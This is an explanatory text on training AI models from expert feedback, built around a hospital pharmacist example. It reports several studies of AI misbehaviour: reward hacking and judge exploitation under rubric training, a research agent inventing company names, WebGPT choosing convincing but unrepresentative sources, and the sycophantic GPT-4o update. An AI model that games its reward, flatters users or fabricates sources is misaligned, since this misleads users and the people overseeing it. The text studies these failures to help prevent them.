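*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared corrections to the search with supplied answers and simple ratings, using a dataset called FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search). All the teachers were crowdworkers. The researchers first asked 152 of them what they would want from a chatbot with internet access. This produced 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau or choosing gravel for a driveway.

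Crowdworkers then tried to complete these tasks with a bot. The main comparison used two bots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which both write a search query, read the results and reply. The crowdworker marked each reply good or bad. If it was bad, they wrote what was wrong and chose whether the cause was the search query, the use of the results, or something else. Depending on the cause, they then supplied a better query, selected a relevant passage from the results, or wrote a better reply. The bot continued from the correction, so even a poor bot could make progress. Three crowdworkers later reviewed each conversation, and in 90.4% of cases at least two of them considered the task complete.

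The researchers trained copies of each bot on different parts of this feedback. They used the supplied replies and better queries for ordinary fine-tuning. They used the selected passages the same way for SeeKeR, which writes out the relevant knowledge before it replies. BlenderBot 2 has no such step, so they trained it to produce the passage as an extra task, hoping this would also improve its replies.

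### How DIRECTOR uses bad examples

Ordinary fine-tuning can't use a bad reply, because it would only make the bot more likely to write it again. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, solved this by adding a classifier to the language model. At every step, the language model computes how likely each next token is, and the classifier estimates how likely the text is to count as good if that token comes next. The method multiplies the two:

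P(next token | text so far, good) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(good | text so far, next token)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the software rescales the products to add up to 1. The formula follows from Bayes' rule.

Suppose the hospital's assistant is about to write either "monitor" or "stop". The language model gives "monitor" a probability of 0.6 and "stop" 0.3. After training on the pharmacist's ratings, the classifier gives "monitor" a 0.1 chance of being good and "stop" a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the two numbers for each word gives 0.06 for "monitor" and 0.27 for "stop". If these were the only two options, the assistant would now choose "stop" 82% of the time instead of 33%.

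DIRECTOR trains its language model on good replies only, and its classifier on both good and bad replies. The classifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives the correct label. An earlier method, FUDGE, ran a separate classifier on every candidate token, which is slow. DIRECTOR's classifier shares most of its network with the language model and scores all the candidate tokens at once.

A crowdworker labels the whole reply and doesn't mark the faulty word. The classifier has to learn which words are faulty from many labelled replies, so the method probably suits a hospital with thousands of ratings better than one with fifty.

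### Results and unequal numbers of labels

Crowdworkers talked to the trained bots and judged their replies with the same form. The table gives the share of replies that they marked as good:

| Feedback used for training | SeeKeR | BlenderBot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 33.2% |
| Written comments | 51.3% | 37.0% |
| Supplied answers | 52.2% | 40.3% |
| Good/bad labels, with a reward model choosing among drafts | 53.7% | 36.1% |
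| Good/bad labels, with DIRECTOR | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Search-step corrections | 56.7% | 42.0% |
| Search-step corrections and good/bad labels, with DIRECTOR | 59.1% | 47.0% |

Search-step corrections did better than supplied answers for both bots, and adding good/bad labels helped further. The corrections and labels seem to fix different faults. Before training, crowdworkers blamed the search query for 11.9% of SeeKeR's replies. This fell to 8.6% after search-step corrections, but only to 10.9% after good/bad labels with DIRECTOR. Good/bad labels did more to reduce faults in the reply itself, which fell from 13.2% to 10.7%, compared with 12.2% after search-step corrections.

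The bot's design also mattered. Correcting search steps outperformed supplying answers by 4.5 percentage points for SeeKeR and 1.7 for BlenderBot 2. In BlenderBot 2, problems with using search results rose from 18.6% to 20.8% after the corrections, perhaps because it has no separate step for choosing a passage. A hospital should therefore find out which steps its assistant carries out separately before asking the pharmacist to correct them.

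However, the comparison doesn't show that one search correction teaches more than one supplied answer. The training data from the first round contained 6,601 supplied answers, 12,054 search-step corrections (5,179 queries and 6,875 passages) and 38,523 good/bad labels. Xu and colleagues don't report how many labels they used in each condition or whether they tried to make the numbers equal.

The ranking of the three kinds of feedback depends on whether one compares total gains or gains per label available. Per thousand labels, search-step corrections helped SeeKeR most, adding about 0.61 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for supplied answers and 0.16 for good/bad labels. Supplied answers helped BlenderBot 2 most, adding about 1.08 points, compared with 0.73 for search-step corrections and 0.12 for good/bad labels. These per-label averages are crude, since the first thousand labels usually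 help more than the last.

The conditions also mixed different kinds of labels. The training data for supplied answers could also include replies that crowdworkers had marked as good, which brings in information from the ratings. It also isn't clear whether the search-step condition included the supplied answers. If it did, its gain per thousand labels would fall to about 0.40 for SeeKeR and 0.47 for BlenderBot 2, below the gain from supplied answers for both models.

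The different kinds of correction also came from different replies. Crowdworkers corrected a query only when they blamed the search and wrote an answer only when they didn't, so the supplied answers came from conversations where better searching was less likely to help. A fair test would collect every kind of correction for the same replies, train on equal numbers of each, and record how long each correction took.

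The study's conclusion is still useful to a team that collects whatever feedback its users give. The team should record which step failed and train on the corrections as well as the ratings. But the study doesn't show how the pharmacist should spend her next hour.

It also suggests that bots may not transfer what they learn about searching to unfamiliar subjects. The researchers tested the bots on tasks missing from the training data, using a score called F1 to measure how closely their wording matched reference replies. Search-step corrections left BlenderBot 2 almost unchanged, at 15.4 compared with 15.3 before training, while supplied answers raised it to 17.0. SeeKeR fell from 20.8 to 19.9 with search-step corrections. However, F1 can give a good reply a low score if its wording differs from the reference.

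Corrections given to one model can still help train a later one, though. BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on search corrections that crowdworkers had given to smaller bots, along with other conversation data. 64.8% of its replies were good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, a model of the same size that only had a few examples in its context. The pharmacist's corrections may still be useful after the hospital replaces its assistant.

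### Choosing the next steps of a research agent

A deep research agent plans an investigation, runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In a June 2026 test, one agent visited about 630 web pages for a single revision and wrote more than 9,000 words. Experts couldn't correct every query and passage at that scale, but they can help decide what the agent should do next.

In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions with nineteen computer science researchers over five weeks and about 450 hours. Each researcher picked 50 questions that people had asked an existing research system. For each question, a language model proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining concepts with analogies. The researcher ticked the actions they wanted, an agent wrote a report, and the researcher judged whether the agent had carried out each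 action well. This produced 8,103 choices and 5,230 judgements.

The agent was better at carrying out actions than the language models were at proposing actions people wanted. Researchers accepted 79.8% of proposals to summarise key points and 77.4% of proposals for comparisons, but only 48.6% of proposals to connect the question to another field. They most often rejected an action because it narrowed the question too much. They cited the system's limitations in only 19 cases.

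Balepur and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5 could predict these choices. They used macro-F1, which weighs accepted and rejected actions equally and is 1 for perfect predictions. Random guessing scored 0.497. GPT-5 scored 0.614 when its context included examples from all the researchers, and 0.683 when it included past choices by the researcher whose choices it was predicting. Each researcher also wrote five rules to describe their ideal system. GPT-5 scored 0.603 with these rules and 0.631 with rules that a model had inferred from the researchers' past choices. People's choices thus seem to contain information that they leave out when they describe what they want.

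However, the researchers' choices changed over time. Five months later, 18 of them revisited four of their questions and chose again. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.672, close to GPT-5's 0.664 on the same questions. Individual scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. Some researchers had changed their goals. One first wanted definitions of fall detection because they suited the intended audience, but later rejected them because the researcher already knew what a fall was.

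In a final experiment, 18 researchers asked ten new questions each, and GPT-4.1 proposed actions using different information about them:

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Share of actions accepted |
|---|---|
| The question and the researcher's past choices | 85.7% |
| The question only | 81.7% |
| The question and the researcher's written rules | 74.1% |
| The question and papers the researcher had picked | 68.2% |

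The past choices served as examples in the model's context, and its weights didn't change. Adding them worked slightly better than using the question alone. The researchers chose according to what they wanted to read, so the experiment doesn't show that the reports became more accurate. For example, a doctor who ticks "keep it short" may lose a warning that a pharmacist would insist on including.

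The pharmacist should let the assistant propose next steps, then tick the useful ones herself and briefly record why she chose them. These records can serve as examples for later questions. She should also note who the answer is for, since a step that helps a junior doctor may be unnecessary for a specialist.

### Steering during a run

Choosing actions in advance can't help with problems that only appear during the search. Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of research agents for *InterDeepResearch*. The users complained that they couldn't follow what the agent was doing, redirect it while it worked, or easily trace a conclusion to its source.

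The team built a system with three linked views: a chat that describes each step, a graph that shows which steps depend on which, and cards with the text the agent has found or written. A user can stop the agent at any time, quote a passage and send an instruction. The system can also trace a sentence in the agent's notes back through earlier steps to the original source. To save context space, it replaces older search results with pointers to the full text but keeps the user's instructions.

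Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a recruiter looking for the Chinese founders in a group of start-ups. She sees that the agent is searching at random and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. When the agent later runs into many missing web pages, she checks the list, discovers that the agent has invented some of the company names, and tells it to follow the list in order. A pharmacist could step in similarly if an assistant started checking drugs that were not in the patient's record.

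Fifteen frequent users of research agents tried the system on a set task and then on one of their own. On a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 4.80 for making the process clear, 4.40 for flexible steering and 4.47 for satisfaction with the results. But they tried no other system for comparison, and the researchers didn't measure whether steering made the results more accurate. The system also did well on two search benchmarks, but it ran without steering in those tests, so they don't show how much steering helps.

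Steering also takes attention, and Pan and colleagues didn't compare the effort it requires with the effort of correcting a finished report. A hospital could reduce the effort of steering by having the agent pause at set points, for example after choosing its sources and before writing.

### Feedback on the research process

An expert can also wait for the first report and then explain how the agent should improve its research. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark with rubrics written by experts. The tasks came from ten fields, including medicine, law and finance.

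The feedback came from GPT-4.1 rather than a human expert. The model received the rubric results for the agent's report, looked for patterns in what the report had covered and missed, and wrote advice on two or three themes. It could advise the agent to consult original laws rather than summaries, for example, but the agent had to find the missing facts itself. GPT-5.2 marked the reports against the rubrics.

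Three models took turns as the research agent. Each wrote a first report and then revised it, once with only a general request to improve it and once with the feedback. Each agent then revised the second of these versions again, after another round of feedback. The scores below are on DRACO's normalised scale, which gives more weight to some criteria than to others:

| Agent's model | First report | Revision without feedback | Revision with feedback | Second revision with feedback |
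|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Without feedback, the agents searched more but hardly improved. One round of feedback raised the score by about 12 points on average, with the largest gains in the breadth and depth of the analysis. In a task on detecting deepfakes, the agent was asked in feedback for specific detection systems and original legal texts. It found both, and its score rose from 50 to 79.

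When the agents revised their reports, they also broke parts that had been right. In its first revision with feedback, GPT-4.1 met 37% of the criteria it had previously missed but failed 17% of those it had previously met. In the second revision, it met 219 criteria it had previously missed but failed 281 it had previously met. The software made the agents rewrite the whole report each time, and GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its citations in the second revision. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% and lost far fewer of the criteria it had met, although it used much more computation. A second revision helped the GPT models mainly when the report was still weak.

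These gains probably overstate what an expert could achieve without a rubric. The feedback came from the same rubric used for scoring, so GPT-4.1 already had information about which gaps would count. A pharmacist might miss some of those gaps and notice others that the rubric left out. Still, the results show that an agent can benefit from advice about how to search, even when the advice doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini date from April 2025, and newer models may find more of their own gaps without feedback.

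The pharmacist can limit the losses by asking for changes to one section instead of a new report. She should keep the old version and compare it with the new one, especially the warnings and doses she has already checked.

### Real sources and misleading quotations

An answer can cite a real and reliable source that doesn't support what it claims. The assistant might advise watching for muscle pain and cite the hospital's page on clarithromycin, although that page tells doctors not to combine the drugs. The link works and the title looks right, so a doctor may not read further. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's false statements were usually mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information. They also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on it too much.

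Menick and colleagues told their raters to count an answer as supported only if the quotation alone convinced them that the whole answer was true. Even answers and passages that people had selected for an existing dataset passed this test only 83.5% of the time. The pharmacist can apply the same test to each claim separately, since one quotation may support the interaction but not the recommended alternative.

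A quotation can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose a reference states that patients may take a certain drug with most antibiotics of clarithromycin's class, and adds in the next sentence that clarithromycin is an exception. An assistant that quotes only the first sentence gives dangerous advice, even though the quotation is exact. GopherCite's software guaranteed exact quotations, but its reward model received the quotation without the rest of the page, so it could not have detected a missing exception.

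Training on such judgements can make the problem worse. Nakano and colleagues noted that their method gave the model an incentive to choose references that people would find convincing, even if they didn't represent the evidence fairly. WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When someone asked whether a wish would succeed after a dream about it, the model found an unreliable source and replied that the power of thought could make a wish come true. GopherCite did no better on truthfulness in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, even though it scored highly for supported answers, because a document can support a false claim.

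The interface should therefore show the text around each quotation and the date of the source. For important questions, the pharmacist can also ask the assistant to search for evidence against its answer. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence on both sides. Even when an answer includes a quotation, the model may not have based its answer on the passage it quotes. GopherCite wrote its answer before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected how the model had reached the answer.

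### Advice that doesn't suit the model

Good advice doesn't help if the agent can't get the evidence. In a task about the finances of CME Group, an exchange operator, Sabharwal and colleagues found that the agent had used annual figures from other websites instead of the company's quarterly filings. After feedback that correctly directed it to the filings, the agent recovered some of the figures but reported that one important cash-flow figure was unavailable, and the calculations that depended on it failed. The agent also replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one while rewriting the report. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1. Before the pharmacist sends an assistant to a database, she should make sure the assistant can open and search it.

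An expert's search habits may not suit the model. She may type a short query because she knows which results to ignore, or go straight to a familiar page and miss a newer one. She also remembers what she read ten minutes ago. WebGPT started each step with a fresh context and had only a written summary of its earlier steps, so a person's next click could depend on something the model no longer had. The model could also try many more searches than a person would. Nakano and colleagues suggested this as one reason choosing the best of 64 attempts worked so well.

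This evidence is indirect, but the pharmacist can test her search habits on her own questions. An engineer can run her queries and the model's on a set of questions for which she has marked the right passage, then count how often each finds it. If the model's queries do as well as hers, she can leave them alone and spend her time on choosing passages. If hers do better only on the hospital's own reference, the engineer should train the model to search that reference as she does and leave its searches of other sources unchanged.

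## Rating the model's outputs

An expert such as a pharmacist can also let the assistant search and write on its own, and judge only the result. She doesn't have to write an answer or follow a search, but her judgement has to contain enough information for a model to learn from.

### From a click to a critique

The simplest rating is a click for good or bad. It shows whether an output should become more or less likely, but not why, so DIRECTOR, which learns from such labels, needs many of them. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes another method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that uses only whether each output was desirable. Clicks suit raters who are busy with other work, such as doctors on a ward, and answers that are plainly safe or unsafe.

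A score records how good an output is, but people use scales differently. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that explain discharge instructions to simulated patients. One physician gave 42 of 45 conversations the top score for clarity, and another scored about one point lower throughout. On clarity and clinical relevance, their scores were within one point of each other 85–90% of the time but identical only 40–55% of the time. They agreed that most conversations were good but couldn't reliably rank them, and training needs a ranking. Some qualities are also harder to score than others. *MATRI* (2026) had three medical professionals score a maternal health assistant. Measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, their agreement was 0.45 for correctness and only 0.14 for communication. Scores work best when one expert gives them all or when each point on the scale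 has a written definition.

When experts compare two outputs instead of scoring each one, they don't need to agree on what score counts as good, so a strict expert and a lenient one can still pick the same output. Comparisons are useful for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as clarity. They are a poor way to judge safety on their own, because one draft can be preferred even when both are dangerous.

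With a rubric, the expert or a program judges each criterion separately, so the marks show which part of the answer failed. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated grader of health assistants agreed with a panel of six experts at a kappa of 0.787 when it used yes/no criteria, compared with 0.431 for a grader that judged answers as a whole. A rubric takes time to write, so it makes most sense for questions that recur or outputs that a program will mark in large numbers.

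A critique gives the most information because the expert can say what to change. It is the best choice for new or puzzling failures, when nobody yet knows which criteria to write. However, it needs an extra step before training, because written comments can't go directly into a formula that takes a number.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model takes a question and an output and returns one number, r, as its prediction of the pharmacist's rating. If she has compared outputs, developers usually link these numbers to her choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

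P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two drafts have the same number, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher draft a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to a dangerous draft that recommends watching for muscle pain and 0.2 to a safe draft that tells the doctor to stop the simvastatin. These scores imply a 73% probability that the pharmacist will prefer the dangerous draft, but she chooses the safe one. The loss is −log of the 27% probability assigned to her choice, or 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the safe draft's score and lowering the dangerous draft's. If she had chosen the dangerous draft, the loss would have been only 0.31 and the scores would have changed less.

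The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between two drafts' numbers, so adding 10 to every number doesn't change them. A high number therefore means that raters would probably prefer the draft to others like those in the training data, not that the draft is safe. The formula also puts all outputs on a single scale. If one pharmacist prefers short answers and another wants every alternative listed, a reward model trained on both sets of preferences will learn a compromise that may suit neither.

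### Training against the scores

The reward model's numbers can now serve as the scores in reinforcement learning. A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares their scores with one another:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four drafts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last draft more likely and the other three less likely.

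If all the drafts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with good/bad labels. When each draft has a 10% chance of being good and the model writes eight, all eight will be bad 43% of the time. The model is thus most likely to learn nothing from the questions it does worst on. A more detailed score helps because it can distinguish a nearly good draft from a very bad one.

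Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They can also leave the weights unchanged and use the reward model only to pick the best of several drafts, as with WebGPT. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the change in the language model's probability for each output as that output's score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

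### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example of a model trained on demonstrations and then on comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), choosing people who had done well on a screening test. The test measured sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs, not professional knowledge.

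The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs each, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Ranking is efficient because a single ranking of nine outputs provides 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the outputs.

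Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They also preferred it to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations in about 73% of comparisons, which suggests that training on rankings improved the outputs considerably. In tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

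Two contractors agreed on which output was better 72.6% of the time. The reward models did about as well, predicting 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had learned from and 69.6% of other contractors' choices. So the results didn't depend on a few people's tastes, but contractors who agree can still miss the same errors. They can see whether an answer follows an instruction, but most would not know that simvastatin and clarithromycin are dangerous together.

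### Expert rubrics as rewards

Experts can supply that knowledge by comparing outputs, but their reasons are then encoded in a reward model's weights, which are hard to read. Rubrics put the reasons in writing. HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, showed that physicians could write rubric criteria in large numbers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test pairs 5,000 conversations about health with 48,562 physician-written criteria, or about ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, communication and attention to context, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets.

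When judging whether an answer meets each criterion, newer models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, as GPT-4.1 did on PRBench. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with human graders in medicine and science. The models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, which the researchers place within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and PRBench.

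In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics for training as well as testing. They sorted criteria into four weighted classes: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfalls (0.9). They worded pitfalls as errors to avoid, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the error. The score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

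The pharmacist could write such a rubric for the simvastatin question. The long draft in the table explains the interaction well but says the patient can take both drugs and watch for muscle pain. The short draft says only that the drugs interact and that the doctor should stop the simvastatin during the course.

| Criterion | Weight | Long draft | Short draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the two drugs interact | 1.0 | Met | Met |
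| Tells the doctor to stop the simvastatin or choose another antibiotic | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids suggesting that watching for muscle pain is enough | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Lists the signs of muscle damage | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Score | 3.9 in total | 2.0 / 3.9 = 0.51 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 |

Reinforcement learning would make the short draft more likely. The marks also show how to improve it, which a bare 0.74 would not.

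### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. In the runs with rubrics, a model judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up the weights.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Model judge's score out of ten | 23.9% |
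| Model judge's score out of ten, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Here the reference answers helped more as source material for a rubric than expert answers did as demonstrations. A pharmacist who has already written a set of answers might therefore ask a model to draft rubrics from them, then correct the drafts. But the test also marks answers against rubrics, which favours training on rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found the opposite with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 35.1 on HealthBench after fine-tuning on ready-made answers and 31.9 after reinforcement learning with rubrics. Which method does better probably depends on the quality of the answers and how easily the model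 can learn from them.

The strongest recent gain with expert-written rubrics comes from Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells expert data and so has an interest in the result. Their experts wrote 1,000 prompts with many interlocking requirements each, mostly for business writing and scheduling, and between 10 and 40 criteria for each prompt. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on them raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points and improved its results on two outside tests. On the new prompts, it came within half a point of a model about 60 times its size that hadn't had this training. A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria. The number of perfect answers on 81 new prompts rose from 21 to 30, and the answers became a third shorter.

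A rubric can also teach a model to search. At Vanguard, an investment company, Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade about 100 search queries that a model had rewritten, and to explain each grade. They turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a model judge applied during training alongside an automatic check of whether the search had found the answer. Rewrites of the same question received different scores for 44% of questions, compared with 6.5% under a plain hit-or-miss reward, so the model could learn from far more questions. Search results improved by up to 6%. The researchers used a public set of general questions rather than financial ones. The gain comes from the combined reward, so it doesn't show how much the experts' grades contributed.

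### Writing criteria that a program can mark

During training, a language model usually checks answers against the criteria, so the pharmacist has to write criteria that can be applied literally and without knowledge of the subject. She could follow the same routine as the experts who worked with Mehta and colleagues. They first read several model answers and restated in their own words what the user wanted and why. After drafting a criterion, they marked an answer by hand and checked that the model judge gave the same verdict. They then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion asked for a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the criterion's author had to define what counted as alliteration.

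The researchers also recommend including the answer in the criterion. "Suggests a suitable alternative antibiotic" makes the judge rely on its own knowledge of pharmacology, while a list of the hospital's accepted alternatives only requires it to compare names. Criteria should also be narrow, but not so narrow that a wrong answer earns partial credit. If the pharmacist has one criterion for naming a drug and another for giving a dose, a draft with the right drug at a dangerous dose may earn half the marks or more. She should combine them into one that requires the right drug at the right dose.

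Colleagues can help remove bad criteria. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts independently voted to keep or delete each proposed criterion and suggested changes. A criterion needed at least two votes to be kept.

A model can write the first draft of a rubric, but it tends to miss what makes an expert's rubric valuable. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models given no examples captured some of the general intent of human-written rubrics but not their fine detail or clinical grounding. Showing the models rubrics for similar questions helped.

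In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model write several rubrics, keep the one that best separated good answers from bad, and then add and remove criteria. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than the best earlier automatic method's scores did.

### Learning from critiques

Critiques need a different procedure, because a model can't learn from a written remark in the way it learns from a score. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, convert critiques into new answers:

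1. The model writes an answer, and a person describes what is wrong with it and how to fix it.
2. A second model rewrites the answer, using the critique.
3. A check removes any rewritten answers that are still not good enough.
4. The original model is ready for ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining answers, without the critiques.

They tested this on short programming tasks. In one example, the program was supposed to add up every other number in a list, but it added up all of them. The critique described this error and how to skip every second number.

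The model, CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, solved 26% of the test tasks on the first attempt before any training. It solved 22% after fine-tuning on the reference solutions and 36% after learning from critiques instead. Learning from critiques also worked better than fine-tuning on programs that people had repaired by hand. This may be because a rewritten answer keeps much of the model's own wording, which Chandra and colleagues found easier for models to learn from.

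Chen and colleagues also collected up to 5,000 critiques of summaries from crowdworkers. Learning from critiques matched or beat fine-tuning on human-written summaries at every amount of data tested. Combining critiques with comparisons produced the best summaries. A reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of several summaries, and the chosen summaries were about as good as human-written ones.

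The pharmacist could probably write "don't advise monitoring, tell them to stop the simvastatin" much faster than a full answer. In the programming experiment, automatic tests removed every rewritten program that still failed, but she would have to read the rewritten answers herself. The experiment's rewriting model had also learned from repairs that people wrote, so the method still needed some demonstrations. A current model may be able to follow her critique without this training.

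### When scores rise and answers get worse

A reward model or a rubric only approximates the expert's judgement. If training optimises the score too strongly, the model may learn to produce outputs that score well but that the expert would reject. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

A well-meant addition could make the pharmacist's rubric fail in this way. Suppose she adds two criteria with a weight of 0.7 each, one for reminding the doctor to check the patient's other medicines and one for mentioning kidney function. The long draft meets both and the short draft meets neither. The long draft now scores 3.4 out of 5.3, or 0.64, and the short one 2.9 out of 5.3, or 0.55, so training would favour the long draft, which is the dangerous one.

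*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* documents this problem in a model trained on medical questions. After reinforcement learning with weighted rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria cover, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

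The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what the rubric rewarded. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% didn't restore their lost quality, so length was not the main cause of the loss.

They propose grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The pharmacist could group the three criteria about the danger and what to do, which together weigh 2.9, and put the other four in a second group that weighs 2.4. The long draft would then score 0.45 and the short, safe draft 0.55, so the safe one would win again. In the study, grouped criteria with added conditions for failure raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained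 model's 54.1. With larger groups, all of a model's drafts are also more likely to get the same score, and the model then learns nothing from the question.

Mahmoud and colleagues put more emphasis on what rubrics leave out. In the medical rubrics they studied, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something. Few criteria penalised false, irrelevant or excessive content, which is harder to list in advance. After training, judges who used the rubric preferred the new model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The two explanations are compatible, because adding up points matters most when nearly all the points reward extra content.

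The model can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were giving credit for half of a two-part criterion, assuming something the answer never stated, and accepting a mention of the right topic in place of the right claim.

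In both studies, the training rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection, and the judges were all language models, so the studies don't show how often rubrics written by experts would fail. The damage varied by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model for writing and general conversation. Still, a medical team has good reason to look for the problem.

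### Spotting the problem with fresh expert ratings

The training score can't reveal over-optimisation, because it rises whether or not the answers improve. The pharmacist should therefore regularly compare the current and original models' answers to the held-back test questions, without knowing which model wrote which and without looking at the rubric. If the training score keeps rising while she increasingly prefers the original model's answers, the engineer should stop training and return to an earlier version.

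The ratings have to be fresh because training produces kinds of answers that didn't exist when she gave her earlier ones. Fifty comparisons give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so they would miss a small decline but easily detect one as large as Mahmoud and colleagues found. Fresh ratings can't catch every problem, since some outputs mislead even careful raters.

When she prefers an original answer, she should mark both answers against the rubric herself. If the judge marked criteria as met and she disagrees, the team needs a better judge or clearer wording. If she agrees with the judge's marks but still prefers the original, the rubric is missing something or has the wrong weights. If the team uses a reward model, it should collect comparisons of the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest.

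An engineer can also watch for warning signs without an expert's help, such as answers that grow much longer or contain more factual claims. For a more precise signal, Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its context, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric, relative to the likelihood with it. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the stronger judges' highest score. When it falls, it would be a good time to ask the pharmacist for another round of ratings.

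### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

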